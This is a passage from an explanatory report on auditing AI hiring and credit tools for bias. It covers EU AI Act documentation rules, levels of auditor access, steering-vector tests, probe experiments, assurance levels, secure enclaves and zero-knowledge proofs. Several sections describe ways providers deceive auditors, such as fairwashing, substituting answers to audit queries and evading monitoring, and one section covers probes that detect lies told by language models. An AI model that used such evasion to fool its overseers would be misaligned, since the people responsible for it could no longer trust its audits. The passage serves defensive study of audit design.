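The AI Act turns part of this practice into law, and Annex IV even uses the word "datasheets". Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, "as applicable" to the system. These items bear most directly on bias:

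| Item | What the provider must document | What an auditor of the hiring tool could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Purpose, version and relation to earlier versions | Whether the tests and the complaint concern the same version |
| 2(a) | Development steps, including the use of other companies' pre-trained models | Which parts the provider made or changed itself |
| 2(b) | Design choices, with reasons and assumptions about the people concerned; what the system optimises; trade-offs | Why the provider chose managers' ratings as the target |
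| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Whether the 30-hour filter appears |
| 2(e) | An assessment of the human oversight the system needs | Whether recruiters can understand and question a score |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance, and how the system will stay compliant | Whether routine retraining includes a new bias test |
| 2(g) | Test data, metrics for possible discrimination, and signed and dated test reports | Whether the provider set its tolerance before it saw the result |
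| 3 | Accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable sources of discrimination | Whether the tool works worse for people with part-time careers |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the provider reports one bias measure and not another |
| 5, 6 | Risk management, and relevant changes over the system's life | Whether a known risk led to a change |
| 9 | The plan for monitoring after release | Whether anyone will compare groups in live use |

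The instructions for deployers have to include results for specific groups only "when appropriate". Item 3 partly closes this loophole, because the authorities can still expect to find those results in the technical documentation, along with the bias profile if the draft European standard is adopted as drafted.

Item 2(g) covers "all test reports", which on a plain reading includes reports of failed tests. It is less clear whether it includes tests of rejected candidate models, since a provider could argue that a discarded model was never part of the system. Item 2(d) requires only a general description of the data, so a provider could comply with an account that contains no hashes and does not link particular decisions to particular datasets.

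Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. activeMind.legal's *Article 18* page lists the technical and quality management documents, the notified body's decisions and approved changes, and the declaration of conformity, but not the weights, the code or the training data. Years later, an authority might have a signed report of a bias test but no way to rerun the test. A provider that wants its tests to remain repeatable should also keep the model files for those ten years, along with whatever data the law allows it to keep.

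The Act also requires automatic logs. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* page, these must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after release, and let deployers supervise the system in operation. They form the decision log, the first link in the chain, and do not cover training. An engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute recommends recording inputs, outputs, times and the changes that users make. An auditor can use the record of changes to find out whether recruiters overrule the tool more often for women than for men. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercises. This concern is reasonable, but a log of everything recruiters do could also be used to monitor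 them, so it needs limits.

### The simplified form for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. The 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. The European Parliament and Council gave the reason that these firms face similar administrative burdens. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, firms that choose this option must use a form drawn up by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept it.

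The relief makes sense for a company with ten employees, which has nobody to write hundreds of pages. But the harm from a biased hiring tool depends on how many people it screens, and a small company can sell one tool to hundreds of employers. The form could safely shorten the description of hardware and user interfaces. If it also reduced the test results to a box marked "tested for bias", an auditor would lose the counts for each group, which take up less than a page and are needed to check the claim.

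### What developers log and disclose

Few developers seem to save bias results routinely. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the logs of 85 open-source projects would support continuous auditing, in which checks run throughout a system's life. Each project used at least one of 20 software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. Of the 5,733 calls to these libraries in the projects' code, 118 (2.1%) concerned fairness and 89.3% concerned privacy. A few projects can account for thousands of calls, so the gap is smaller when projects are counted instead. Fairness functions appeared in 14 projects and privacy functions in 26.

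The researchers then classified a sample of 340 logging statements, the lines of code that write something to a log:

| What the statement recorded | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 14.1% |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 3.2% |

Apart from the few unclear ones, none of the 340 sampled logging statements recorded a fairness measure, which suggests that fewer than about 1 in 100 logging statements do. The projects may have saved some results elsewhere, such as in a notebook or report, and hobby and research code may differ from a commercial hiring tool. But the researchers chose these projects because they used such libraries, so typical projects probably log even less about bias.

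Foalem and colleagues propose logging fairness measures, such as the impact ratio, alongside accuracy and settings. They surveyed developers about the proposal, but only 22 of the 2,735 people they emailed responded. The proposal would be more useful if programs also logged the counts behind each ratio.

The best evidence of what builders of large general-purpose models disclose is an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These include the instructions given to people who write training data, the methods for filtering data, a change log, and code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the risk tests. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

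Scores fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the team replaced some indicators and made others stricter. The team also added new companies, some of which scored low. But Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, and some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

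Training data was among the most opaque subjects. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model's capabilities. Similar overlap can also undermine public bias tests such as BBQ.

Developers that release a model's weights don't necessarily release the other records an auditor needs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release weights, averaged 30 points on the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) later compared 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires, though it also describes a Swiss public model released with its weights, data and training code.

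A company that scores low on the index publishes little, but it may still keep excellent lineage records and show them only to auditors under a confidentiality agreement. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. This may be enough for an appointed auditor, but independent researchers and journalists have no access to those channels.

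### Plenty of tools for measuring, few for everything else

Auditors already have software for calculating bias measures. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 audit tools, including guides and checklists as well as software, and draws on interviews with 35 practitioners from companies, governments, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups. About 190 of the tools help to set or manage standards, about 120 measure or explain a model's performance, and about 45 help to discover harms. About 13 give auditors controlled access to a developer's data or models, a similar number support campaigns for change, and two help to communicate results.

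The standards category is large partly because it includes 75 statements of principles, and only 8% of its tools contain any code or data. A developer may learn from these tools that documentation is important but get no help producing it.

In the interviews, a government auditor said that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are" and whether it makes sense to join them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed to help auditors manage or process such data. Interviewees also reported that companies often left out, or only partly disclosed, how they had sampled data, where it came from, which version of a model was in use and why they had made their design choices. A good lineage would supply nearly all of this information, but not the reasons for the design choices.

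The collection consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations and ends in September 2023, so newer products may have filled some gaps. Measuring tools also can't make an audited organisation commit to fixing problems. In an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, over 65% said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.

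### Whether documentation becomes a paper exercise

Sceptics expect providers to write most of this documentation shortly before the deadline, for a file that nobody reads. Self-assessment under the AI Act makes this a serious worry, and some evidence supports it. In 2022 Amy Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer questions from a datasheet. They found that the company's documentation was ad hoc and that participants did not connect the questions with the ethical problems behind them. One developer in Foalem and colleagues' survey wrote that logging did nothing for responsible AI "because the top-down commitment is missing".

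But documents can change what people notice. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they worked with it. The 11 who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The experiment was small, and engineers who notice a problem may not fix it. Still, it suggests that a datasheet can help if engineers get it while they are still making choices, whereas a file written for the conformity assessment comes too late.

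Heger and colleagues' participants wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and to be automatic wherever possible. Automatic capture also helps auditors, because a program that records every training run will include runs that developers might prefer to leave out. Gebru and colleagues, however, opposed automating datasheets, arguing that writing the answers makes people reflect on the data. Both views are reasonable if developers apply them to different records. A program should save the hashes, settings, counts and test results. The person who decided to drop part-time employees from the data should have to explain why, and would ideally see while writing the explanation that the filter removes 30% of the women and 5% of the men.

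Even accurate records achieve little if their readers can't act on them. In guidance issued in 2011, US bank regulators asked for critical review of a bank's models by people with the competence, incentives and influence to bring about changes. There is less evidence on how much such authority matters, but the Amsterdam project allows one comparison. The council of welfare recipients objected to the model but had no power to stop it, whereas the official who received the pilot results had that power and used it. The pilot also provided much stronger evidence than the council had, so authority probably doesn't fully explain the different outcomes.

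A developer can build some of this authority into its release process. The publishing software can block a new version if the dataset's hash, the results for each group or a named reviewer's approval is missing. Since a team can fill any required field with nonsense, the reviewer should also pick one published result at random and ask someone outside the team to reproduce it from the records alone. The developer should delay the release if that person fails. In Amsterdam, a check like this before the pilot might have revealed the missing training and test split while there was still time to save it.

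## How much access an auditor needs

An outside auditor can use a developer's records and saved models only if the developer shares them. According to *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, commenters named lack of access to AI systems' components as one of the chief barriers to accountability. Developers have reasons to refuse, because wider access can expose trade secrets, personal data and security weaknesses. Whether wider access is worth that risk depends on what the auditor needs to find out.

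### Why queries alone may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, whether the concern is dangerous capabilities or discrimination. Their argument has five premises:

- There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A test can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but no finite number of tests can prove that there is none without further assumptions.
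- Auditors can't test the parts of a system separately. A filter on the outputs, for example, may hide a fault in the model behind it.
- The result depends on which inputs the auditor happens to choose. A system may pass a simple test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system to pass it.
- Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often wrong. Language models' own explanations also tend not to match how they reached a decision.
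- A failed test gives the developer little help with the remedy. The developer can train the model on the cases that failed, but this may leave the underlying fault in place.

The huge number of possible inputs is a serious problem when an auditor is searching for one rare failure, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, but it hardly matters when measuring an average. An auditor who tests 2,900 randomly chosen applicants from each group can estimate the gap in selection rates quite precisely without knowing how the tool would treat anyone else. An average can still miss a rule that affects few people, such as a penalty for graduates of one small college, and such a rule is as hard to find as any other rare failure.

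Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that interpreting an audit requires knowing what access the auditor had. They also warn that a poor audit may lead the public or regulators to trust a system that nobody has examined properly. Deeper access does not guarantee a good audit, since the auditor may still have the wrong incentives.

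### The case for testing inputs and outputs

The opposite view has had support from industry. While lobbying over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways, such as input and output testing, to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things a developer could open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and the way its components connect, without the weights) and the trained model. The same data can produce models that differ in fairness, as the experiments with random seeds showed, and so can the same training procedure or skeleton. An auditor who examines only these three can find warning signs but can't establish how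 the finished system behaves, whereas querying the trained model provides direct evidence. Cen and Alur therefore regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit.

There are also practical reasons to audit a system by querying it. Queries reveal less about the developer's technology than other forms of access do. An auditor can run them before release, on situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works for a scorecard and a neural network, so a regulator can use it for many products without redesigning it whenever a developer changes the architecture.

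Cen and Alur compare auditing a program with auditing human recruiters. With recruiters, the auditor would have to assemble everyone involved in hiring and ask them to judge test applications, and the recruiters could easily behave better than usual. Cen and Alur argue that a program gives the auditor the same answers it would give in practice, but this is true only if the developer connects the auditor to the real program and passes on its real answers.

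Cen and Alur accept that queries are sometimes insufficient, because they can't reveal what the developers intended, which often matters in US law, or whether they followed good practice. Like Casper and colleagues, they want auditors to have at least black-box access and accept that some audits need more, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues would give deep access to any audit that calls for close scrutiny, whereas Cen and Alur would start with queries and add only what a particular test requires. They think auditors often don't need access to the entire development pipeline. To work out what a test requires, they suggest treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Once the auditor has fixed the hypothesis, the burden of proof and the acceptable rate of errors, they can use statistics to determine how much more evidence they need.

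Annex VII of the AI Act follows neither proposal exactly, since it starts with documents and data and leaves the model's parameters until last.

### What white-box access adds to a bias audit

Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with a language model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor can query the model and collect examples in which it treats conservatives and liberals alike. An auditor who can also see the model's activations, its internal values, can train a second program to predict a user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference, which is stronger evidence of equal treatment than any collection of examples.

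The same test is less useful for sex or ethnicity. Language models usually pick up such information easily from a name or a pronoun, and a model may represent an applicant's sex internally without using it in the decision. To find out whether the model uses it, the auditor has to change the internal value and check whether the decision changes.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes a way to test a model for bias by changing its activations. The auditor first uses a set of texts to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to gender or race, similar to the directions Karvonen and Marks used to correct hiring decisions. The auditor then takes a test case, such as a loan application, and removes or neutralises any explicit mention of the attribute. While the model processes the case, the auditor moves its activations to a neutral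 point and pushes them along the direction by 11 different amounts, for example from strongly masculine to strongly feminine. The auditor records the model's decision each time and fits a straight line to the results. The slope measures how strongly the decision depends on the attribute, and the auditor compares it with a tolerance.

Cyberey and colleagues tested steering on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four simulated tasks. For university admissions and medical questions, both steering and black-box tests found little bias, mostly under one percentage point, so steering does not find bias in every case. In credit scoring, a black-box test of Llama 3.1 showed a difference of less than one point between women and men, while steering gave a score of 5 points, with men more likely to be classed as bad risks.

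The largest disagreements came from a task in which the model had to convict or acquit a defendant on the basis of nothing but a sample of the person's speech. Cyberey and colleagues ran two black-box tests. One compared African American and White mainstream dialects, and the other stated the speaker's race. They also ran the steering test twice, with race directions taken from two different sets of texts. In the table, a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants, in percentage points:

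| Model | Black-box, dialect | Black-box, race stated | Steering, dialect texts | Steering, racial identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul 7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

An auditor who stated the defendant's race would have concluded that all four models favour Black defendants, perhaps because developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. An auditor who varied only the dialect would have found very little. Steering indicated a bias against Black defendants every time, but the size of the effect is less dependable. For Saul, a model trained on legal texts, the effect was 19.7 points with one set of texts and 4.6 with the other, probably because the two steering directions came from different layers of the model and had different scales.

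Steering also has a more basic weakness as evidence of discrimination. A bias that appears only under steering might never affect anyone, because in real use the model receives details about defendants and applicants as text, and nobody adjusts its activations. Cyberey and colleagues addressed this by varying the inputs in another way, and report that the new black-box test exposed biases their original one had missed. This suggests that an auditor can use white-box access to find out where to look, then check with realistic inputs whether people are affected.

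### What outside-the-box access adds

Suppose a black-box test shows that a hiring tool selects 30% of CVs that list full-time work, but only 18% of the same CVs when the work is listed as part-time. The auditor knows that part-time work lowers an applicant's chances, but not why the model learned this. The cause might be a filter on the training data, like the 30-hour rule described earlier, or managers who gave part-time staff lower ratings. Each would need a different remedy. To tell which it is, the auditor needs the data and the development records.

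Casper and colleagues describe several other uses for such records:

- If the people who labelled the data or rated the model's answers were not a representative group, the auditor knows which social biases to test for.
- The developer's internal test results help the auditor concentrate on what the developer did not test.
- If the developer says it has corrected a fault, the auditor can compare the versions before and after and examine the data used for the correction.

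A duty to disclose may itself lead developers to take fewer risks, because they know that someone will examine their decisions.

The training procedure includes the objective, which can itself cause problems. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 began to give an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The change promoted emotional content. The company's data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the objective earlier could at least have asked the company to justify the weighting. The US health-care algorithm also had a faulty objective. The developer had trained it to predict costs, which an auditor could not have learned from its scores alone.

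A diagram of the system's components can be just as useful. Cen and Alur describe a hiring system that first sorts applicants into job categories and then scores the applicants in each category with a different program. An auditor who sees only the final recommendation might not think to check whether the sorting step sends equally qualified women and men to different categories.

Developers closely guard the details of their training procedures, which Cen and Alur consider arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial system. However, the details that matter most for bias, such as the target, the filters and the options the team rejected, are probably less valuable to a competitor than the engineering that makes training fast and cheap. A developer could often disclose those details and withhold the engineering.

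### An experiment with access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied whether an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. They considered access, the number of queries the auditor can send, and computing capacity. Disputes about access tend to overlook the last two.

The auditors in their experiment were small neural networks, called probes, which the researchers trained to carry out an audit. A probe's number of parameters represented the auditor's computing capacity. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's yes-or-no decision. At the next, it also received the raw score behind the decision. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between the input and the output. The layer nearest the output was added first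 and the one nearest the input last. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times with different random seeds.

**Measuring a gap.** For this task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented records with five inputs, one of which was the person's group. To produce a wide range of demographic parity gaps, they rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. They trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had already measured, then tested how well the probes could estimate the gaps of 253 new ones from between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

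For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where 0.10 is a gap of ten percentage points. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no decisions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

**Detecting falsified answers.** A developer can cheat by returning the model's real answer to a different record from the one the auditor submitted. As the substitute, Goyal and colleagues used the most similar record for which the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. In a hiring audit, the tool might reject a woman while the developer shows the auditor the "select" that it gave to a similar applicant.

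Probes given only the decision had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so internal access helped, but the probes were still far from reliable. Using more than about 100 queries per model added little, and larger probes rarely helped.

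Less careful cheating was much easier to catch. In a variant of the experiment, the developer used the nearest record with the opposite answer. The model's confidence on such records was usually low, so their raw scores were close to zero, and a probe with access to the raw scores could identify them almost perfectly.

The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. But even with the most data and access, the AUC of the probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

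### Why the answers differ, and how far they carry over

An auditor can estimate the demographic parity gap from the model's decisions alone, but the difficulty is sampling error. If selection rates are near 30%, an auditor who tests 50 people from each group and subtracts one rate from the other has a margin of error of plus or minus 18 percentage points. Testing more people reduces that margin more directly than examining the model's hidden layers does.

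An auditor can't detect a falsified answer from the output alone, because "select" looks the same whether it belongs to this applicant or another. The auditor has to check whether the model's computation matches the applicant's record. The first hidden layer works directly on the input, so it probably keeps traces of the record the model received, some of which later layers lose.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors could bargain over these resources. A developer that refuses to reveal activations might offer more queries or pay for more computing. This would be a fair exchange for measuring a gap but a bad one for checking honesty, since extra yes-or-no answers did not help the probes. Measuring the gap also depends on honest answers, because if the developer falsifies them, more queries only make the auditor more confident in a wrong estimate.

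These figures should not be treated as rules for real audits. Each classifier had only 865 parameters, so the largest probes for measuring gaps were more than 200 times the size of the model they audited, which would be impossible with a commercial language model. The records were synthetic and had only five inputs, far fewer than a CV contains. The experiment also stopped at 100 queries for measuring a gap, whereas an auditor of a hiring tool could send thousands, in which case internal access would add even less. Finally, a probe needs computing capacity to learn how to estimate a gap, but a human auditor already knows how to subtract, so computing capacity may help less in an ordinary audit.

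The test for falsified answers covers only one way of cheating, and the experiment did not include access to the weights. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on the same record and compare the answers without a probe. The auditor would still need to confirm that those weights belong to the system in use, which the safeguards in the next section address.

Only the lie-detection task used large models, and it was not about bias. Goyal and colleagues accept that results for one kind of audit may not apply to another, and that other methods might achieve more with the same resources. The broad pattern is still believable because it follows from what each task requires. For example, an auditor can count how many women a neural network selects without access to its hidden layers.

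### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues approach access from the other end, by asking how much confidence the public should have in a conclusion. Their proposal for the most advanced AI companies has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each includes the access of the levels below it. In the table, "grey-box" access means a partial view of the model's internals:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What the audit could still miss |
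|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with output scores; a little internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; parts of the training data; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
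| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, for example through compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

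The January 2026 proposal recommends that every frontier developer reach at least AAL-1 and that the leading ones aim for AAL-2 soon. It describes the two highest levels as not yet feasible.

The proposal is about safety and security. Its glossary lists biased outputs as one kind of unintended behaviour, but only where the behaviour is serious enough to risk large-scale harm. A company could therefore pass an audit at a high level without anyone comparing how its model treats men's and women's CVs. The proposal's costs are for audits of very large companies, and an audit of one hiring model should be much cheaper.

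Bias auditors could adopt the practice of stating the level of assurance next to the result. "We found no gap above five points in three weeks of API tests" is a useful finding if the reader also learns that the auditor took the developer's word for which version was tested. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Under that rule, a developer that hides its results for disabled applicants could not receive a clean report on disability.

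The order of the levels is less suited to auditing for bias. An auditor gets parts of the training data at AAL-2 and gets the full data only at AAL-3, along with the models' internals. For a hiring or credit tool, the data and the reasons for choosing the prediction target are usually more useful than the internals, so the auditor should have both from the start.

### Which kinds of access a bias audit would use

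Brundage and colleagues also list 37 types of access in six groups. Many of them would be useful in a bias audit:

| Group | Examples from the list | Use in a bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| System access | Queries, the live version, versions with fewer safeguards, fine-tuning, activations, weights, rules for routing requests between models | Queries to the live version in every audit; internals if the auditor doubts the answers or can't explain a gap |
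| System information | System prompts, lineage, training documents, test results, logs, records of computing use | Nearly all of it, especially lineage and test results |
| Governance and process | Board minutes, internal reports, approval emails, staff interviews | Who chose the target and tolerance, and what happened after a failed test |
| Operations and context | Meetings, walkthroughs of a process, messages about incidents | How staff use the system's scores |
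| External feedback | Complaints, letters from researchers | Complaints from people the system rejected |
| Public information | System cards, regulatory filings, press coverage | Whether public claims of fairness match the records |

Routing rules are easy to overlook, but they can create bias even when neither model is biased on its own. Some products send simple requests to a cheaper model, and if questions in non-standard English go there more often, the people who ask them get worse answers. Records of computing use matter less for bias, because their main purpose is to reveal training runs that a company has not disclosed.

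The list omits people's group membership and what happened to them after a decision. An auditor could have every item on it and still be unable to calculate a selection rate for women. Anyone who adapts the list for bias audits should add group labels, real outcomes and the instructions given to the data labellers.

### Matching access to the question

Companies and regulators often negotiate access as a single package, which encourages auditors to ask for everything and developers to offer only an API. It would be better to decide first what the audit has to establish. That decision also helps in choosing an auditor, because assessors embedded in a company can see a great deal but may be less independent than outsiders with limited access.

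For most bias audits, a reasonable starting package is queries to the live version, group data and the development records. White-box access then becomes necessary if the auditor suspects that the answers are false, or if a language model shows a gap that neither the inputs nor the records explain. The table gives the least access that can answer each question:

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Why less is not enough |
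|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap? | Black-box access and test cases from each group; counts of each group's decisions are enough if the system is already on trial, as the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues suggest | The same data and code can produce models with different gaps |
| What causes it? | Black-box access to find which inputs change the decision; outside-the-box access to find the development choice responsible; white-box access if the cause lies inside a complex model | A gap alone is consistent with many causes |
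| Was the process sound? | Outside-the-box access, including rejected models, failed tests and interviews with staff | A careless team can release a model that passes by luck |
| Are the answers genuine? | Raw scores to catch careless cheating; hidden layers or weights for anything better, with proof that the audited model is the one in use | A plausible false decision looks the same as a real one |

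## Protecting secrets and confirming which model was audited

Auditors worry that the system they test is not the one that makes decisions about people. Access to the model's weights would help them, but developers worry that an auditor will leak the weights, training data or trade secrets.

A developer usually knows when an audit is under way and can answer the auditor differently from ordinary users. When this makes an unfair system look fair, researchers call it fairwashing. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes a similar case that did not involve bias. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the searches Japanese regulators ran for scam advertisements and deleted the advertisements those searches would find, instead of filtering scams systematically. Companies can also mislead outsiders by mistake, as Facebook did when it gave academics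 faulty data that undermined published research.

### On-site inspection and remote execution

One way to protect secrets is to bring the auditor to the data. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how the US government does this with confidential statistics. Approved researchers enter a secure building without their own electronics, analyse the data on a government computer and leave without their results. An employee then reviews their code, runs it and sends them the output.

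An AI developer could offer the same arrangement to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, and let them inspect almost anything, including the weights. OpenMined warns that such agreements are almost impossible to enforce once information has left the site, so the physical controls matter more than the agreement. On-site visits are also slow and hard to repeat for every new version, and the auditor sees only a model on the developer's computer, which may not be the deployed one.

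With **remote execution**, the auditor's code travels instead of the auditor. OpenMined's software, PySyft, works like this:

1. The developer puts the real data and model on its own server, along with mock versions in the same format.
2. The auditor downloads the mock versions and uses them to write the test code.
3. The auditor submits the code, and the developer approves or refuses it.
4. The server runs the approved code on the real data, and the auditor downloads only the result.

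This suits the EU's rules on sensitive data, because the auditor can leave with only the counts for each group. The developer has to prepare realistic mock data and pay someone to review code, but the auditor can ask questions that a ready-made interface wouldn't support.

The main drawback of remote execution is that the developer can veto tests. A developer could approve a test for sex bias and refuse one for disability bias, so the contract should limit the grounds for refusal and let the auditor publish a list of refused tests. Remote execution also doesn't prove that the server holds the real data and model.

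### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected chip, or part of one, that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. OpenMined describes two features that make enclaves useful for audits. The manufacturer builds in a secret key, so people can encrypt data that only this chip can read. The chip also calculates a hash of the software it is running, which outsiders can check from a distance through a process called remote attestation.

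The developer can therefore send its weights to the enclave, and the auditor can send the test cases, without either seeing what the other sent. Before sending anything, both check that the enclave is running the test program they agreed on. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that outsiders can then verify that a specific model took a specific test and that nobody altered the results. An enclave can also combine data from organisations that don't trust each other, such as a bank's decisions and a statistics office's records of ethnicity.

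Secure hardware is fast. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), a study of audits for US banks, describes its speed as close to that of ordinary computing but does not measure it. However, everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protections of Intel's SGX enclaves with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks. Attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave, so it excludes live decisions unless the company makes those in an enclave too.

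### Zero-knowledge proofs

A **zero-knowledge proof**, which depends on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer, lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation on hidden inputs gave a stated result. The auditor learns nothing about the inputs beyond what the result reveals. For example, a developer could prove that its secret model selects women and men at rates within five percentage points of each other on a given set of applications.

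To build the proof, software rewrites the whole calculation as equations, from the model's first multiplication to the final count of selected people. It encodes these equations in polynomials, which the developer commits to and can't change later. The developer then has to show that the polynomials have the right values at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at relatively few points, so a false calculation almost certainly fails the check. Checking a proof often takes milliseconds, but producing one takes far longer than running the model.

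*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gave some of the first realistic figures for how long these proofs take. In its system, the developer first proves that its weights came from training on a particular hidden dataset, and can then prove the answer to any agreed question about the data or the weights. Proving one training step on one image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

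The cost of a whole audit depended on what it tested. Checking whether a film recommender had pushed an item down its ranking cost about $10. An audit that trained the recommender twice to measure the effect of a change cost $8,456. A check for demographic disparity in an image dataset cost $108, but the 1,020 training images were photographs of flowers, so that figure shows only the cost of the computing.

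The system reveals the model's architecture. It also can't detect tampering with the training data, because a proof would confirm that the model came from those data whatever was in them.

Newer systems handle larger models or larger tests:

| Study | What the developer proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH* | Fairness on the queries of real users | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per query, after the user has the answer |
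| Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK* | Fairness calculated from the weights and summary information about the inputs | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds in total |
| Uddin and colleagues | The demographic parity gap on 32,768 real mortgage applications | Logistic regression with four inputs | 32 proofs, each under 4 seconds |

These times are not directly comparable because each system proves something different. Zhang and colleagues gain much of their speed by not running the model on anyone's record, so their proof does not give the gap among actual applicants. Uddin and colleagues used real applications, and their result was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full test data. They had to split the calculation into 32 parts because a single running total failed beyond a few thousand records.

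Proofs are still hard to scale to large language models. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proofs of training as prototypes that still have to scale beyond toy examples. One attempt to address this is *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents a method for language models that hides the weights, activations and training data from the auditor.

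Many tools that score applicants or borrowers are much smaller than a language model, so proofs may already be practical for them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where nobody wants to trust a hardware company and the evidence must be checkable again later. For a constant stream of decisions, it recommends proving only a sample. Where people are willing to trust the manufacturer, it recommends secure hardware.

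| Protection | What stays hidden | What the auditor can be sure of | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
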